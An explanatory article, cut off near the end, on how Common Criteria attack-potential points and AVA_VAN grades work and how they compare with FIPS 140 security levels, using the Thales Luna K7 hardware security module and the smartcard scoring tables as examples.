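# Attack potential ratings in the Common Criteria and the FIPS 140 security levels

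## How security products are certified

The Common Criteria (CC) and FIPS 140 are the two main public schemes for certifying that a product protects secrets. In both, the product's maker has an independent laboratory examine it, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The CC, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408), apply to IT products of any type, from smartcards to operating systems. FIPS 140, a US government standard that Canada also uses, applies only to cryptography, meaning the hardware, software or firmware that encrypts data, signs it and holds the keys.

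The Common Criteria and FIPS 140 both grade the security of products. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators estimate how much effort an attack requires, called its attack potential, and check that the product withstands attackers up to a stated effort. FIPS 140 has four security levels, each of which prescribes the protections a product must contain. Most buyers cannot take a chip apart themselves, so they have to rely on these grades. The grades may also help in judging the protection of newer secrets, such as the weights of an AI model, which are the learned numbers that allow anyone who copies them to run the model.

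Hardware security modules (HSMs) are a convenient example because manufacturers commonly put them through both schemes. An HSM is a tamper-protected device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. For example, a certificate authority sends the HSM a document to sign and receives the signature. The Thales Luna K7 is an HSM card that plugs into a server.

### The Luna K7 under the Common Criteria

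The developer, Thales DIS CPL Canada, was also the sponsor, meaning that it requested and supported the evaluation. It first had to specify what the certificate would cover, which is called the target of evaluation (TOE). Common Criteria (2022) defines a TOE as a set of software, firmware or hardware, possibly with its guidance documents. For the Luna K7, the TOE is the card, in seven hardware variants and with four firmware versions, but not the server around it.

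The developer also writes the security target, which states what the product claims to protect, against which threats and under which assumptions. Thales (2025), the security target for the Luna K7, lists eight threats, including disclosure of a secret key, misuse of a key and hardware malfunction, and six assumptions about the product's surroundings and users. The laboratory comments on the security target, and Thales revised its document four times between March 2024 and March 2025 in response.

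Protection profiles limit a developer's freedom to leave inconvenient threats out of the security target. A protection profile is a reusable set of security requirements for one type of product, independent of implementation. The Luna K7 follows the European profile EN 419 221-5, which covers cryptographic modules used by trust service providers (companies that provide services such as electronic signatures and seals). Thales claimed "strict" conformance, so it had to adopt every requirement in the profile but could add more.

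Evaluation assurance levels (EALs) are packages of requirements, numbered 1 to 7, that determine how thoroughly evaluators examine a product. A higher EAL requires more design evidence from the developer and more checking by the evaluators, but does not in itself mean stronger defences. *Certification Report Thales Luna K7 Cryptographic Module* (Haak, 2025) gives the result as EAL4 augmented with two further requirements, ALC_FLR.2 and AVA_VAN.5. ALC_FLR.2 concerns procedures for reporting flaws. AVA_VAN.5 is the highest of five grades of vulnerability analysis and requires resistance to attackers with high attack potential. Evaluators calculate attack potential by assigning points for time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment. Vendors often shorten such a result to "EAL4+", which does not identify the added requirements.

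A product can be certified with known vulnerabilities if they are residual, meaning that only an attacker with more attack potential than the evaluation anticipated could use them. The standard distinguishes these from exploitable vulnerabilities, which an attacker can use in the product's intended environment.

SGS Brightsight, a commercial laboratory in Delft, carried out the evaluation. Such a laboratory needs a licence from the certification body and accreditation to ISO 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. Its evaluators repeated the developer's tests, added their own and then tried to break the product's security. Haak reports that penetration testing took 12 weeks in the original evaluation of the Luna K7 and one week in the 2025 renewal. The evaluators spent none of that week on physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which recover keys from signals such as power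 consumption or timing.

This is because the protection profile, EN 419 221-5, assumes that the HSM sits in a protected environment, where the operator guards against theft, physical tampering and attacks on the device's emanations. Threats that violate this assumption fall outside the evaluation, so the evaluators concentrated on logical flaws that would let the HSM's intended users abuse it. The developer did run physical tests to show that the tamper protections work. But no one physically attacked the card in the penetration tests, though a buyer who sees only "AVA_VAN.5" and "high attack potential" could easily suppose that a well-equipped team had.

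TrustCB, the certification body, runs the Dutch national scheme in cooperation with the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations. It oversees the laboratory, reviews its findings and decides on the certificate. The laboratory records its full findings in an evaluation technical report, which is confidential because it contains proprietary information. TrustCB approved that report on 5 September 2025. According to Thales' *Common Criteria/eIDAS Compliance*, the certificate is valid until 5 September 2030.

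### The same card under FIPS 140

FIPS 140 itself fixes the requirements for each level, with no security target, and the vendor chooses a level. Certification applies to a cryptographic module, which is the hardware, software or firmware inside a defined boundary that performs the cryptography. A module can be a complete product, such as the Luna card, or a software library inside a much larger product.

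The vendor writes a public document called a security policy, which describes the module's boundary, algorithms, user roles and physical protections. Thales (2024) lists sixteen versions of the Luna K7's policy between March 2021 and February 2024, many of them responses to comments from the laboratory or the certifier.

The laboratory in this case was Leidos. FIPS 140 laboratories must be accredited by NVLAP, a US programme. They test modules against published requirements and send the results to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run jointly. The CMVP reviews each submission and issues the certificate, which it calls a "validation". Review begins only once the laboratory has paid a fee and the CMVP has staff available. After that, according to NIST's *Modules In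 Process List* (2026), the vendor, the laboratory or the CMVP may have to act next. For the Luna K7, three years passed between the first version of the security policy and the certificate.

That certificate, NIST's *Certificate #4684*, is dated 2 April 2024 and gives the card an overall Level 3. It lists non-invasive security, the part of the standard covering side-channel attacks on an unopened device, as "N/A". The Common Criteria evaluators had excluded side-channel attacks that need physical proximity. Neither certificate therefore covers an attacker who sits beside the card and measures its power consumption.

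| | Common Criteria | FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's public document | Security target | Security policy |
| Laboratory | SGS Brightsight | Leidos |
| Certifier | TrustCB | CMVP |
| Grade | EAL4 with ALC_FLR.2 and AVA_VAN.5 | Overall Level 3 |
| Hardware variants | Seven | Five |
| Firmware | 7.7.0, 7.7.1, 7.7.2, 7.8.5 | 7.8.4, 7.8.5 |
| Valid | 5 September 2025 to 5 September 2030 | 2 April 2024 to 1 April 2029 |

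### What the buyer can read

Buyers of a Common Criteria product can normally read its certificate, certification report (13 pages for the Luna K7) and security target. For a FIPS 140 module, they can read its entry in NIST's public database and its security policy. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University, told Zorz (2026) that a procurement manager would look first for the exact product name and version, the assurance level, the evaluated configuration and whatever the developer has declared out of scope.

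Only firmware 7.8.5 and five of the seven hardware variants appear on both of the Luna K7's certificates. The FIPS certificate originally covered only firmware 7.8.4. A later copy of the certificate in sec-certs' *Thales Luna K7 Cryptographic Module*, part of an open-source database of certificates, shows 7.8.5 and a second validation date of 7 July 2025. A customer who needs both certificates has to run firmware 7.8.5 on one of those five variants.

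Certification can also depend on a product's settings. The Luna K7's FIPS certificate holds only "when operated in approved mode", in which the card uses only approved algorithms and services. Entrust's *nShield 5s certifications* says that this competing HSM fully complies with Level 3 only if customers switch on a FIPS mode, which is off by default. For products that contain a validated module, NIST's *Validated Modules* advises buyers to ask for a signed letter confirming that the module provides all the product's cryptography, and to check the certificate number against the database. NIST does not verify the vendors' product descriptions in the database, and the standard has no supply chain requirements.

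In Bakhtina's account, a Common Criteria certificate gives assurance about the vendor's claims and the evaluation process, and a FIPS 140 certificate gives assurance about the module within its boundary. Neither certifies that the product is secure in general. In her team's 2024 analysis, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities matched to certified products other than smartcards became public after the certification date. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of FIPS 140-3, also states that conformance is not sufficient to make a module secure. It leaves the operator responsible for deciding whether the protection is sufficient for the information at stake. It describes the main aim in designing a security system as "to make the cost of any attack greater than the possible payoff".

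### Where the two schemes came from

Grading a defence by the attacker it can withstand is older than the Common Criteria. In 1991 France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published common evaluation criteria called ITSEC. It treated the evaluators' confidence that a product worked as described separately from its mechanisms' ability to withstand direct attack. The second judgement, "strength of mechanisms", was rated basic, medium or high. A basic mechanism protected against accidental subversion, though a knowledgeable attacker might defeat it. Only attackers with a high level of expertise, opportunity and resources could defeat a mechanism rated high.

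The Common Criteria, which merged ITSEC with American and Canadian criteria during the 1990s, kept the three ratings under the name "strength of function". Evaluators applied them to mechanisms such as passwords, where one can calculate the chance of a successful guess. They searched for other weaknesses in a separate vulnerability analysis. In 2006, version 3.1 combined the two assessments into the present grades, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

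FIPS 140 developed separately. A working group from government and industry wrote FIPS 140-1, published in 1994. According to NIST, the group wanted levels to cover data ranging from low-value administrative records to million-dollar funds transfers to data on which lives depend, and settings from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. It settled on four levels in each of eleven requirement areas. FIPS 140-2 replaced the first version in 2001 and kept the four levels. NIST reviewed the standard after five years, but agreement on a successor had to wait for the 2012 revision of the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. FIPS 140-3, which the US Secretary of Commerce approved on 22 March 2019, takes its requirements from ISO/IEC 19790 and also keeps the four levels.

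### The position in late 2026

The current edition of the Common Criteria is CC:2022, the first major revision since 2017. It has five parts instead of three, and the EALs now have their own part. It also introduced rules for evaluating different parts of a product to different levels of assurance, and "exact conformance", which forbids a security target from going beyond its protection profile. Certificates from the previous edition remain in circulation, including that of the Luna K7, which Brightsight evaluated under version 3.1.

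The EUCC, a European Union scheme based on the Common Criteria, has operated since 27 February 2025 and replaces the national schemes for the products it covers. The Luna K7 still has its certificate from the Dutch national scheme. Based on the same evaluation, TrustCB also declared that the card meets the conditions for listing as a qualified device for creating electronic signatures and seals under the EU's eIDAS regulation.

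According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they require cryptography, and data secured with unvalidated cryptography counts as unprotected plaintext. The same page, last updated in April 2026, gave 21 September 2026 as the last day on which agencies could choose FIPS 140-2 modules for new systems, after which the certificates would move to the program's historical list. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* dates the move to 22 September in its schedule but 21 September in its text. Ivezic's *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (2026), published on 21 September, described the move as taking effect that day.

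A module can move to the historical list because of its age or a change in the rules, so a historical listing does not mean the module is broken. An earlier FIPS 140-2 validation of the Luna K7, NIST's *Certificate #3205*, moved there because NIST had revised its guidance on key establishment. Agencies may keep using a historical module in existing systems after assessing the risk, but they may no longer use a module whose validation the CMVP has revoked.

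Replacements have arrived slowly. In July 2026 FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal use, counted 285 modules under review for FIPS 140-3 and another 234 in laboratory testing. By December, Hurst's collection of public FIPS 140-3 records held 854 entries, according to *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026). Version 3.5 of the widely used OpenSSL library was released in April 2025, and the corresponding module received its certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later. While its new module is in the queue, a cloud provider can stay on the historical one or move to the new one before it is certified. FedRAMP tells providers to record either choice as an open vulnerability.

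## How the Common Criteria score an attack

An AVA_VAN grade depends on how much effort the easiest successful attack on a product takes. Evaluators measure that effort in points, following Annex B of the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CEM, 2022). They add up the points for five factors, and the total is the attack potential the attack requires. An attack that a layman could carry out in an afternoon, on a product anyone can obtain, with free software and public information, scores 0. The highest possible total is 57.

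Annex B is guidance, and the CEM states that the values in it "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for some technologies or environments. A certification body can also require a different method. Smartcards have their own table. As the standards organisation GlobalPlatform (2026) points out, this table scores working out an attack (identification) separately from repeating it on another copy of the card (exploitation), whereas the CEM combines the two.

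### What counts as an attack

The score covers the whole effort of noticing the weakness, working out a method, setting up the equipment and carrying out the attack until it yields something useful. If an experiment reveals only a few bits of a secret key, the evaluators also have to consider how an attacker would get the rest. Further measurements might reveal some, and the attacker could find others by trying every possibility.

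Evaluators can stop before completing an attack once it is clear that the method reaches something the product should protect and that an attacker could realistically finish. They then estimate the remaining effort and record their reasons in the evaluation technical report. In some cases, the only way to prove that an attack is realistic is to perform all of it and count the resources used. The CEM assumes that identification produces a script of step-by-step instructions for attacking another copy of the product.

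### The five factors

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight and 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months respectively; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
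| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none (attack not feasible) |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

**Elapsed time** is the total time an attacker spends finding the potential vulnerability, developing a method and mounting the attack. Any attack that takes more than six months gets 19 points, the maximum for this factor.

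**Expertise** means general knowledge of the technology and of ways to attack it. A layman has no particular expertise. A proficient person is familiar with the security behavior of this type of product. An expert also understands the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, and knows the techniques for devising new attacks. Several proficient people working together still count as proficient. Evaluators can use the "multiple experts" level only if different steps of the attack need experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

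**Knowledge of the product** depends on how closely the developer guards the information the attacker needs. Anyone can get public information, for example from the internet. The developer shares restricted information with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement, and keeps sensitive information within particular teams. Only a few individuals have critical information, on a strict need-to-know basis. The level can vary by product. Source code, for example, is public for an open-source product but may be critical for another. If an attack needs several kinds of information, the most closely guarded kind determines the points.

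**Window of opportunity** measures how much access the attack needs. Longer access makes detection more likely, and an attack on hardware may need many copies because it destroys some of them. "Easy" means less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies. "Moderate" means less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and "difficult" means at least a month or at least a hundred copies. Unlimited access scores 0 because the attacker runs no risk of detection and has no trouble getting enough copies.

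The level "none" has no point value. It excludes the attack from consideration because the attacker cannot get enough access in the product's intended environment. For example, an attack that needs two weeks won't work against a key that changes every week. Regular patrols may also rule out an attack that needs two undisturbed weeks beside a machine, though they do not help if the attacker can reach the machine over a network.

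**Equipment** is standard if the attacker can readily get it, like a debugger, a protocol analyser or a simple attack script from the internet. It is specialised if it takes some but not undue effort to acquire, like power analysis tools or hundreds of PCs linked across the internet. It is bespoke if someone has to produce it specially, if its distribution is controlled or if it is very expensive. An attack that needs clearly different benches of specialised equipment for different steps is also rated as bespoke. An attack that needs different types of bespoke equipment gets 9 points, the maximum for equipment.

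Evaluators can choose values between those in the table when a case falls near a boundary. In the CEM's example, an attack that needs twenty copies of a product could get between 1 and 4 points for access. A design that the developer adapted from a public one could get between 0 and 3 points for knowledge. Two laboratories could therefore reach slightly different totals for the same attack, which matters if the totals fall on opposite sides of a pass mark.

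The factors can also substitute for one another. An expert may need less time than a proficient attacker, and a good tool can replace expertise, particularly once somebody publishes it. If a weakness can be exploited in more than one way, the evaluators consider the lower-scoring combination. Annex B discusses the attacker's motivation but assigns it no points.

### From points to grades

The total places an attack in one of five bands. If the attack succeeds, its band determines which grades the product can still meet.

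| Points needed for a successful attack | Attack potential required | Grades the product still meets | Grades it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.3 | AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All | None |

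This table is easy to misread by one band, because the band describes the attacker who succeeded, not the strongest attacker the product can withstand. Suppose a developer has claimed AVA_VAN.5, which requires resistance to attackers with High attack potential, and the evaluators break the product with an attack worth 21 points, which is the CEM's own example. The product fails because that attack falls in the High band. The strongest attacker it can withstand has Moderate potential, which is enough for AVA_VAN.4 but not for AVA_VAN.5.

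A product passes AVA_VAN.5 only if every attack that works against it needs 25 points or more. As the rules word it, a product fails AVA_VAN.4 if an attacker with "less than" High potential can exploit it, and fails AVA_VAN.5 if an attacker with potential "less than or equal to High" can.

No single factor scores the 20 points needed to pass AVA_VAN.4. An attack that takes more than six months but needs no skill, inside knowledge, special equipment or restricted access scores 19, so the product fails. Most attacks near the top of the scale combine several moderate demands. For example, an attack might need an expert (6 points), restricted information (3), specialised equipment (4) and two weeks of access to the product (4). If the whole attack takes two months, time adds 7 points for a total of 24, and a product claiming AVA_VAN.5 fails. If it takes three months, time adds 10 for a total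 of 27, and the product passes.

Each evaluation assurance level (EAL) includes a minimum AVA_VAN grade. The summary table in Common Criteria's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) lists AVA_VAN.1 for EAL1, AVA_VAN.2 for EAL2 and EAL3, AVA_VAN.3 for EAL4, AVA_VAN.4 for EAL5, and AVA_VAN.5 for EAL6 and EAL7. The Luna K7's result, EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5, is two grades of vulnerability analysis above plain EAL4, which raises the pass mark in the CEM's general table from 14 points to 25.

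### From a list of attacks to a verdict

The evaluators first list the attack scenarios possible where the product will operate. They analyse each scenario on paper and calculate its attack potential. Where necessary, they run penetration tests to confirm or disprove the analysis. They then compare the attack potential of each successful attack with the grade that the developer claimed, and the product fails if any successful attack scores below the pass mark.

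This procedure can be written as a minimum. For an attack *a*, let the total be

P(a) = time + expertise + knowledge + access + equipment.

If S is the set of attacks that succeeded, the product's resistance is

R = the smallest P(a) among all attacks a in S.

The product passes AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 if R is at least 10, AVA_VAN.3 if R is at least 14, AVA_VAN.4 if R is at least 20, and AVA_VAN.5 if R is at least 25. If no attack succeeded, it passes at any grade. A product with ten successful attacks at 30 points each still passes at every grade, but one more at 12 points would rule out the top three. If the evaluators' initial list leaves out an easier attack, the product's real resistance is lower than R.

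The CEM warns that several vulnerabilities may each suggest high resistance when considered separately but justify a lower rating together, because one can make another easier to exploit. Evaluators can depart from the calculated rating for reasons that the five factors don't cover, such as an attack's reliance on an unlikely coincidence.

Evaluators calculate a score only when they are unsure whether an attack is within the assumed attacker's reach, or when they have shown that a vulnerability is exploitable, in which case they must. The CEM places the doubtful cases below Moderate for AVA_VAN.3 and below High for AVA_VAN.4, but two mandatory corrections in the Common Criteria errata print "less than Enhanced-Basic" for both. This is probably a copying mistake, because the only problem those corrections mention is a wrong cross-reference. The pass marks are unchanged.

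People writing a security target or protection profile use the same tables before the evaluation to decide which grade to claim. They score each attack that the product must withstand and take the highest total. If that total falls in the Moderate band, for example, they can choose AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

Published scores for real attacks are uncommon because the evaluation technical report is confidential. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025), in *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, give one from their laboratory at the National Institute of Telecommunications in Warsaw. The evaluated product was software that authorises signatures in a remote electronic signing service, and its protection profile required AVA_VAN.5. The laboratory knew of no recognised catalogue of attacks on this kind of software, so it developed its own attacks and had to show that they were demanding enough.

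They scored the attack with a variant of the table from CSPN, a certification framework for software products. The attack required more than a month (7 points), multiple experts (8), critical knowledge (11), easy access as a user without privileges (1) and specialised software (2), for a total of 29. The CEM gives 4 points instead of 2 for specialised equipment, so the total would be 31 if the work took no more than two months.

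The attack gets 11 points for knowledge because the testers had reviewed the source code to look for weaknesses. If that code were public, the same attack would score 20 in the CEM's table, and a product it broke would fail AVA_VAN.5. So a developer can gain up to 11 points by keeping information secret, without changing the product.

Andrukiewicz and Krawiec wanted to prove that their tests reached the attack potential that AVA_VAN.5 calls for, and the example's 29 points is well above it. A test at that level is good evidence of the laboratory's skill. But under the CEM's rules, an attack worth 25 points or more cannot fail a product at any grade, so the verdict depends on whether a lower-rated attack works.

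### A worked example: guessing a PIN

Annex B of the CEM works through an attack on a system whose users log in with a PIN. The terminals are spread over a wide area, and nothing effectively controls who uses them or for how long. Users choose their own PINs of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no consecutive sequences such as 7, 6, 5, 4, 3. After the sixth failed attempt, the terminal locks for an hour. The count of failed attempts resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without triggering the lock.

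The evaluators assume the worst case for the defender, which is a user who picks only four digits. With no repeated digits there are

10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible PINs.

Seven of these are rising sequences (from 0123 to 6789) and seven are falling ones, which leaves

5,040 − 14 = 5,026.

On average the attacker finds the right PIN halfway through, after 2,513 guesses. At one guess a minute that takes

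2,513 ÷ 60 ≈ 42 hours.

A layman could carry out this attack with standard equipment and no knowledge of the system, so expertise, equipment and knowledge of the system each score 0. The attack's total under the CEM is 1 point.

It is not entirely clear how the CEM arrives at a total of 1. The attack takes 42 hours, which is more than a day and less than a week, so it scores 1 point for time. But the text also describes access to the system as "easy", which adds another point and would make the total 2. Under the definitions, "easy" means less than a day of access, and this attack needs 42 hours at a terminal. That would make the access "moderate", which scores 4 points, and the total 5. The total of 1 makes sense if access counts as unlimited, which fits the description of the terminals best. The system fails all five grades in each case, because all of these totals are below 10.

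The CEM also labels the result inconsistently. Its example gives the attack potential as "not rated" because it falls below Basic, but Basic starts at 0 in the table of bands, so there is nothing below it. The October 2025 version of the Common Criteria errata corrects several cross-references in Annex B but changes neither the example nor the table. Again, the inconsistency does not affect the verdict, because a system that a layman can get into within two days does not resist an attacker with Basic potential.

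Requiring six digits under the same rules would give 151,190 possible PINs, and the average attack would take about 52 days. With unlimited access, that scores 7 points, so the system would still fail every grade. Allowing repeated digits and sequences as well would give a million PINs. If users chose them at random, the average attack would take 347 days and score 19 points, enough for AVA_VAN.3.

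All of these figures assume an attacker with one terminal. The lock in the example applies to the terminal, and the description doesn't rule out guessing at two terminals at once. With two, guessing the original four-digit PIN would take about 21 hours, and the attack would score 0.

### How the search deepens from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5

Evaluators can score an attack only after somebody has thought of it, so the AVA_VAN grades also specify what evaluators must read and how systematically they must look for weaknesses.

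| Grade | Attacker to resist | Pass mark | Developer's documents | Method of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | 10 | Security target and user guidance | Public sources |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | 10 | Also the functional specification, design and security architecture | Public sources and an unstructured analysis |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | 14 | Also a selected part of the implementation | Public sources and a focused analysis |
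| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 20 | Also the rest of the implementation | Public sources and a methodical analysis |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 25 | Same as AVA_VAN.4 | Same as AVA_VAN.4 |

At AVA_VAN.1 the evaluators search public sources, such as mailing lists and security forums, for known weaknesses in the product. They then test the ones that an attacker with Basic potential might exploit. They have the product and its instructions, but the grade does not require design documents.

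At AVA_VAN.2, the evaluators also use the developer's specifications and design to identify possible weaknesses. These documents include the security architecture description, in which the developer explains how the product protects itself from interference and keeps attackers from bypassing its defences. The evaluators decide what to test first by ranking the possible weaknesses by how likely they are to exist, how much attack potential it would take to exploit them and how much control they would give an attacker.

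From this grade upwards, the CEM also gives evaluators five general kinds of attack to consider. Bypassing means avoiding a check, for instance by calling a function that never performs it. Tampering means interfering with the product's defences, for example by overflowing an input buffer or disturbing the power supply. Direct attacks, like the PIN guessing above, test the strength of a mechanism that relies on chance or on a large number of possibilities. Monitoring covers side channels such as timing and power consumption. Misuse arises when poor instructions or an unnoticed wrong setting leave the product insecure.

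The vulnerability analysis does not cover weaknesses in a cryptographic algorithm itself. Evaluators check only that the product implements the algorithm correctly, so an AVA_VAN.5 grade gives no assurance that the algorithm is sound.

At AVA_VAN.3 the evaluators also see a selected part of the implementation representation (the CEM's term for the source code or hardware design from which the developer builds the product). In their "focused" search, they follow up any concerns that arose during the rest of the evaluation, such as an unusually complex interface, and examine a representative sample of the other evidence. They may concentrate on the documents that an attacker could be expected to obtain, and consult protected design documents only to investigate specific concerns. The search of public sources also widens to include conference proceedings and university theses, and covers the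 technologies used in the product as well as the product itself.

AVA_VAN.4 requires a methodical analysis. The evaluators have to set out in advance what they will examine and how, and agree the approach with the certification body. They can no longer work from a sample, and must show that their method takes account of all the information the developer supplied.

At AVA_VAN.5, evaluators read the same documents in the same methodical way as at AVA_VAN.4, but have to consider and test attacks of up to 24 points instead of 19. According to the CEM, the steps for AVA_VAN.5 are copied from those for AVA_VAN.4 "as far as possible", with a stronger attacker in mind. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, by contrast, have the same pass mark, so products at both grades have to resist the same attacker. Evaluators search much more material at AVA_VAN.2, which gives better reason to believe that the product does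 resist that attacker.

From AVA_VAN.2 upwards, CC:2022 also requires developers to list the third-party components in their products. The CEM initially had no matching instructions for evaluators, but the Common Criteria errata added them. Evaluators must now search public sources for vulnerabilities in the listed components and in any specific product in the surroundings that the certified product depends on. A search for the certified product's name alone could miss a flaw in a widely used software library.

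The Swedish certification body, CSEC, already recommended much of this in *Scheme Note 22* (2020), which asks evaluators to search vulnerability databases for all identifiable components, and to report their search terms and their reasons for dismissing results. It also asks them to repeat the search if more than 30 days pass between the vulnerability assessment and the final evaluation report.

### Residual vulnerabilities

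A residual vulnerability is one that only an attacker stronger than the grade assumes could exploit. Evaluators do not have to test for these vulnerabilities, but they must report any they find. At AVA_VAN.2, for example, a vulnerability that takes 10 points to exploit is residual, although it would make the product fail at AVA_VAN.3. At AVA_VAN.5, residual vulnerabilities are those that take 25 points or more to exploit, and the "Beyond High" band is used only for these.

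The CEM requires evaluators to list all exploitable and residual vulnerabilities in the evaluation technical report. For each one, they describe the weakness, explain how they learned of it, name the security requirement it violates, and give the levels and points for the five factors. This would help a buyer who expects stronger attackers than the grade covers, but the report is confidential.

Even the confidential list of residual vulnerabilities may be incomplete. CSEC tells its evaluators that they need to report only those from the next band up. In an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation, these are attacks that require Enhanced-Basic potential, but not Moderate or higher. CSEC reasons that evaluators will typically not recognise vulnerabilities that take a very high attack potential to exploit. That is plausible for a search as limited as the one at AVA_VAN.2, but it also means that the absence of harder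 attacks from the list is little evidence that none exist.

Evaluators can also exclude a vulnerability because of the product's surroundings. If only authorised users can physically reach a device, the evaluators may conclude that nobody can exploit a weakness to tampering, and record that as their reason. The Luna K7's penetration tests excluded physical attacks on similar grounds. Such a conclusion holds only while the operator maintains those conditions. If a buyer installs the device where strangers can enter, an excluded attack may become possible, and it may score far fewer points than the certified grade suggests.

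## Separate scoring for smartcards and hardware security modules

Smartcards and HSMs each have their own scoring table, which replaces the CEM's general one. Both tables divide an attack into identification (devising it and showing that it works) and exploitation (repeating it on another copy of the product). Evaluators score the two phases separately and add the subtotals. The points and pass marks differ from the CEM's, so the same attack can make a product fail under one table but not under another.

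For certificates under the EUCC, the smartcard rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA). ENISA published version 2 as a draft in February 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) brought that version into force for certifications that started on or after 29 December 2025, and let those already under way keep the earlier version. ENISA's public list, *EUCC Certification Scheme*, still gives version 2 as the applicable one.

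### Why the smartcard industry split the score

A skilled team may need months to demonstrate an attack for the first time. If the team then publishes a script on the internet, other people may be able to repeat the attack in a day. ENISA explains that, to manage their risks, those who rely on smartcard certificates need to know how much effort both the first attack and a repeat would take. A bank with millions of cards in circulation, for example, has to worry about criminals who could not have devised the attack themselves.

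The industry also had reasons to want its own point values. In *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, an undated conference presentation, Merle says that researchers study attacks on smartcards intensively, the state of the art changes quickly and powerful attacks are not necessarily costly. An expert group of certification bodies, laboratories, developers and users publishes the rating method and advises on how to interpret it, according to Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*.

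ENISA adds the subtotals for identification and exploitation because the two phases together make up the complete attack. But the sum hides the difference card issuers wanted to see. A card passes AVA_VAN.5 at 31 points, whether its easiest attack scores 25 for identification and 6 for exploitation, or 11 and 20. In the first case, other criminals could repeat the attack much more easily. Buyers can't tell the two cases apart because the subtotals are confidential.

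### The smartcard table

In the table below, the first number in each pair is for identification and the second is for exploitation.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; multiple experts 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; an extra level, critical+, 9/not practical |
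| Access to samples | Fewer than 10 samples 0/0; fewer than 30 1/2; fewer than 100 2/4; more than 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; multiple bespoke 7/8 |
| Open samples | Public or not required 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

Identification includes building any test equipment the attacker needs, and it produces a script. For exploitation, evaluators assume that a different attacker has this script and applies it to another card. For example, an attack may disturb the chip at a critical moment to cause an error the attacker can use. The script specifies when and where to apply the disturbance, so the second attacker doesn't need to search for this. The second attacker may also need less skill, for example if the first had to reverse-engineer the chip's software but the script requires only a time measurement.

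ENISA describes this as a worst case, because rival criminal organisations may not share their methods. Evaluators often estimate the effort of exploitation instead of repeating the whole attack. They score the complete attack once, even if it has several steps.

Time, samples and equipment generally score more points for exploitation than for identification. For example, a few hours of work scores 1 point for identification and 3 for exploitation. This makes sense because an attacker identifies the attack once but has to repeat the exploitation for every card.

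Evaluators rate the time an attacker would need, which can be longer than their own evaluation takes. They rarely attack a card for more than three months. They can use the "over four months" level only if they extrapolate from measurements, rather than relying on intuition or a lucky success.

The "critical+" level covers information that only a few people know, such as the detailed design of a modern chip. Even with an insider's help, an outsider would struggle to extract such a design unnoticed, because the databases are huge and require the developer's own tools to interpret.

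The total determines which attackers the card can withstand.

| Total for the easiest successful attack | Card withstands attackers with | Highest grade the card meets |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic potential | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic potential | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate potential | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 or more | High potential | AVA_VAN.5 |

These bands are labelled by the strongest attacker the card withstands, while those in the CEM's general table are labelled by the attacker who succeeds, which is one step higher. A "Moderate" result therefore means AVA_VAN.4 for a smartcard but only AVA_VAN.3 under the general table. If any factor is "not practical", the attack counts as High regardless of the other factors.

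### Samples and equipment

The smartcard table counts samples (copies of the card) instead of rating the window of opportunity. An attacker can usually obtain cards and study them without a time limit, so the main question is how many the attack needs. It may destroy some cards, work on only a fraction of them or require data from several.

An attack becomes "not practical" if it needs too many samples. The limits depend on *n*, the number of products the developer expects to make:

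identification limit = the smaller of 2,000 and *n* / (1 + (log *n*)²)

exploitation limit = the smaller of 500 and *n* / (1 + (log *n*)³)

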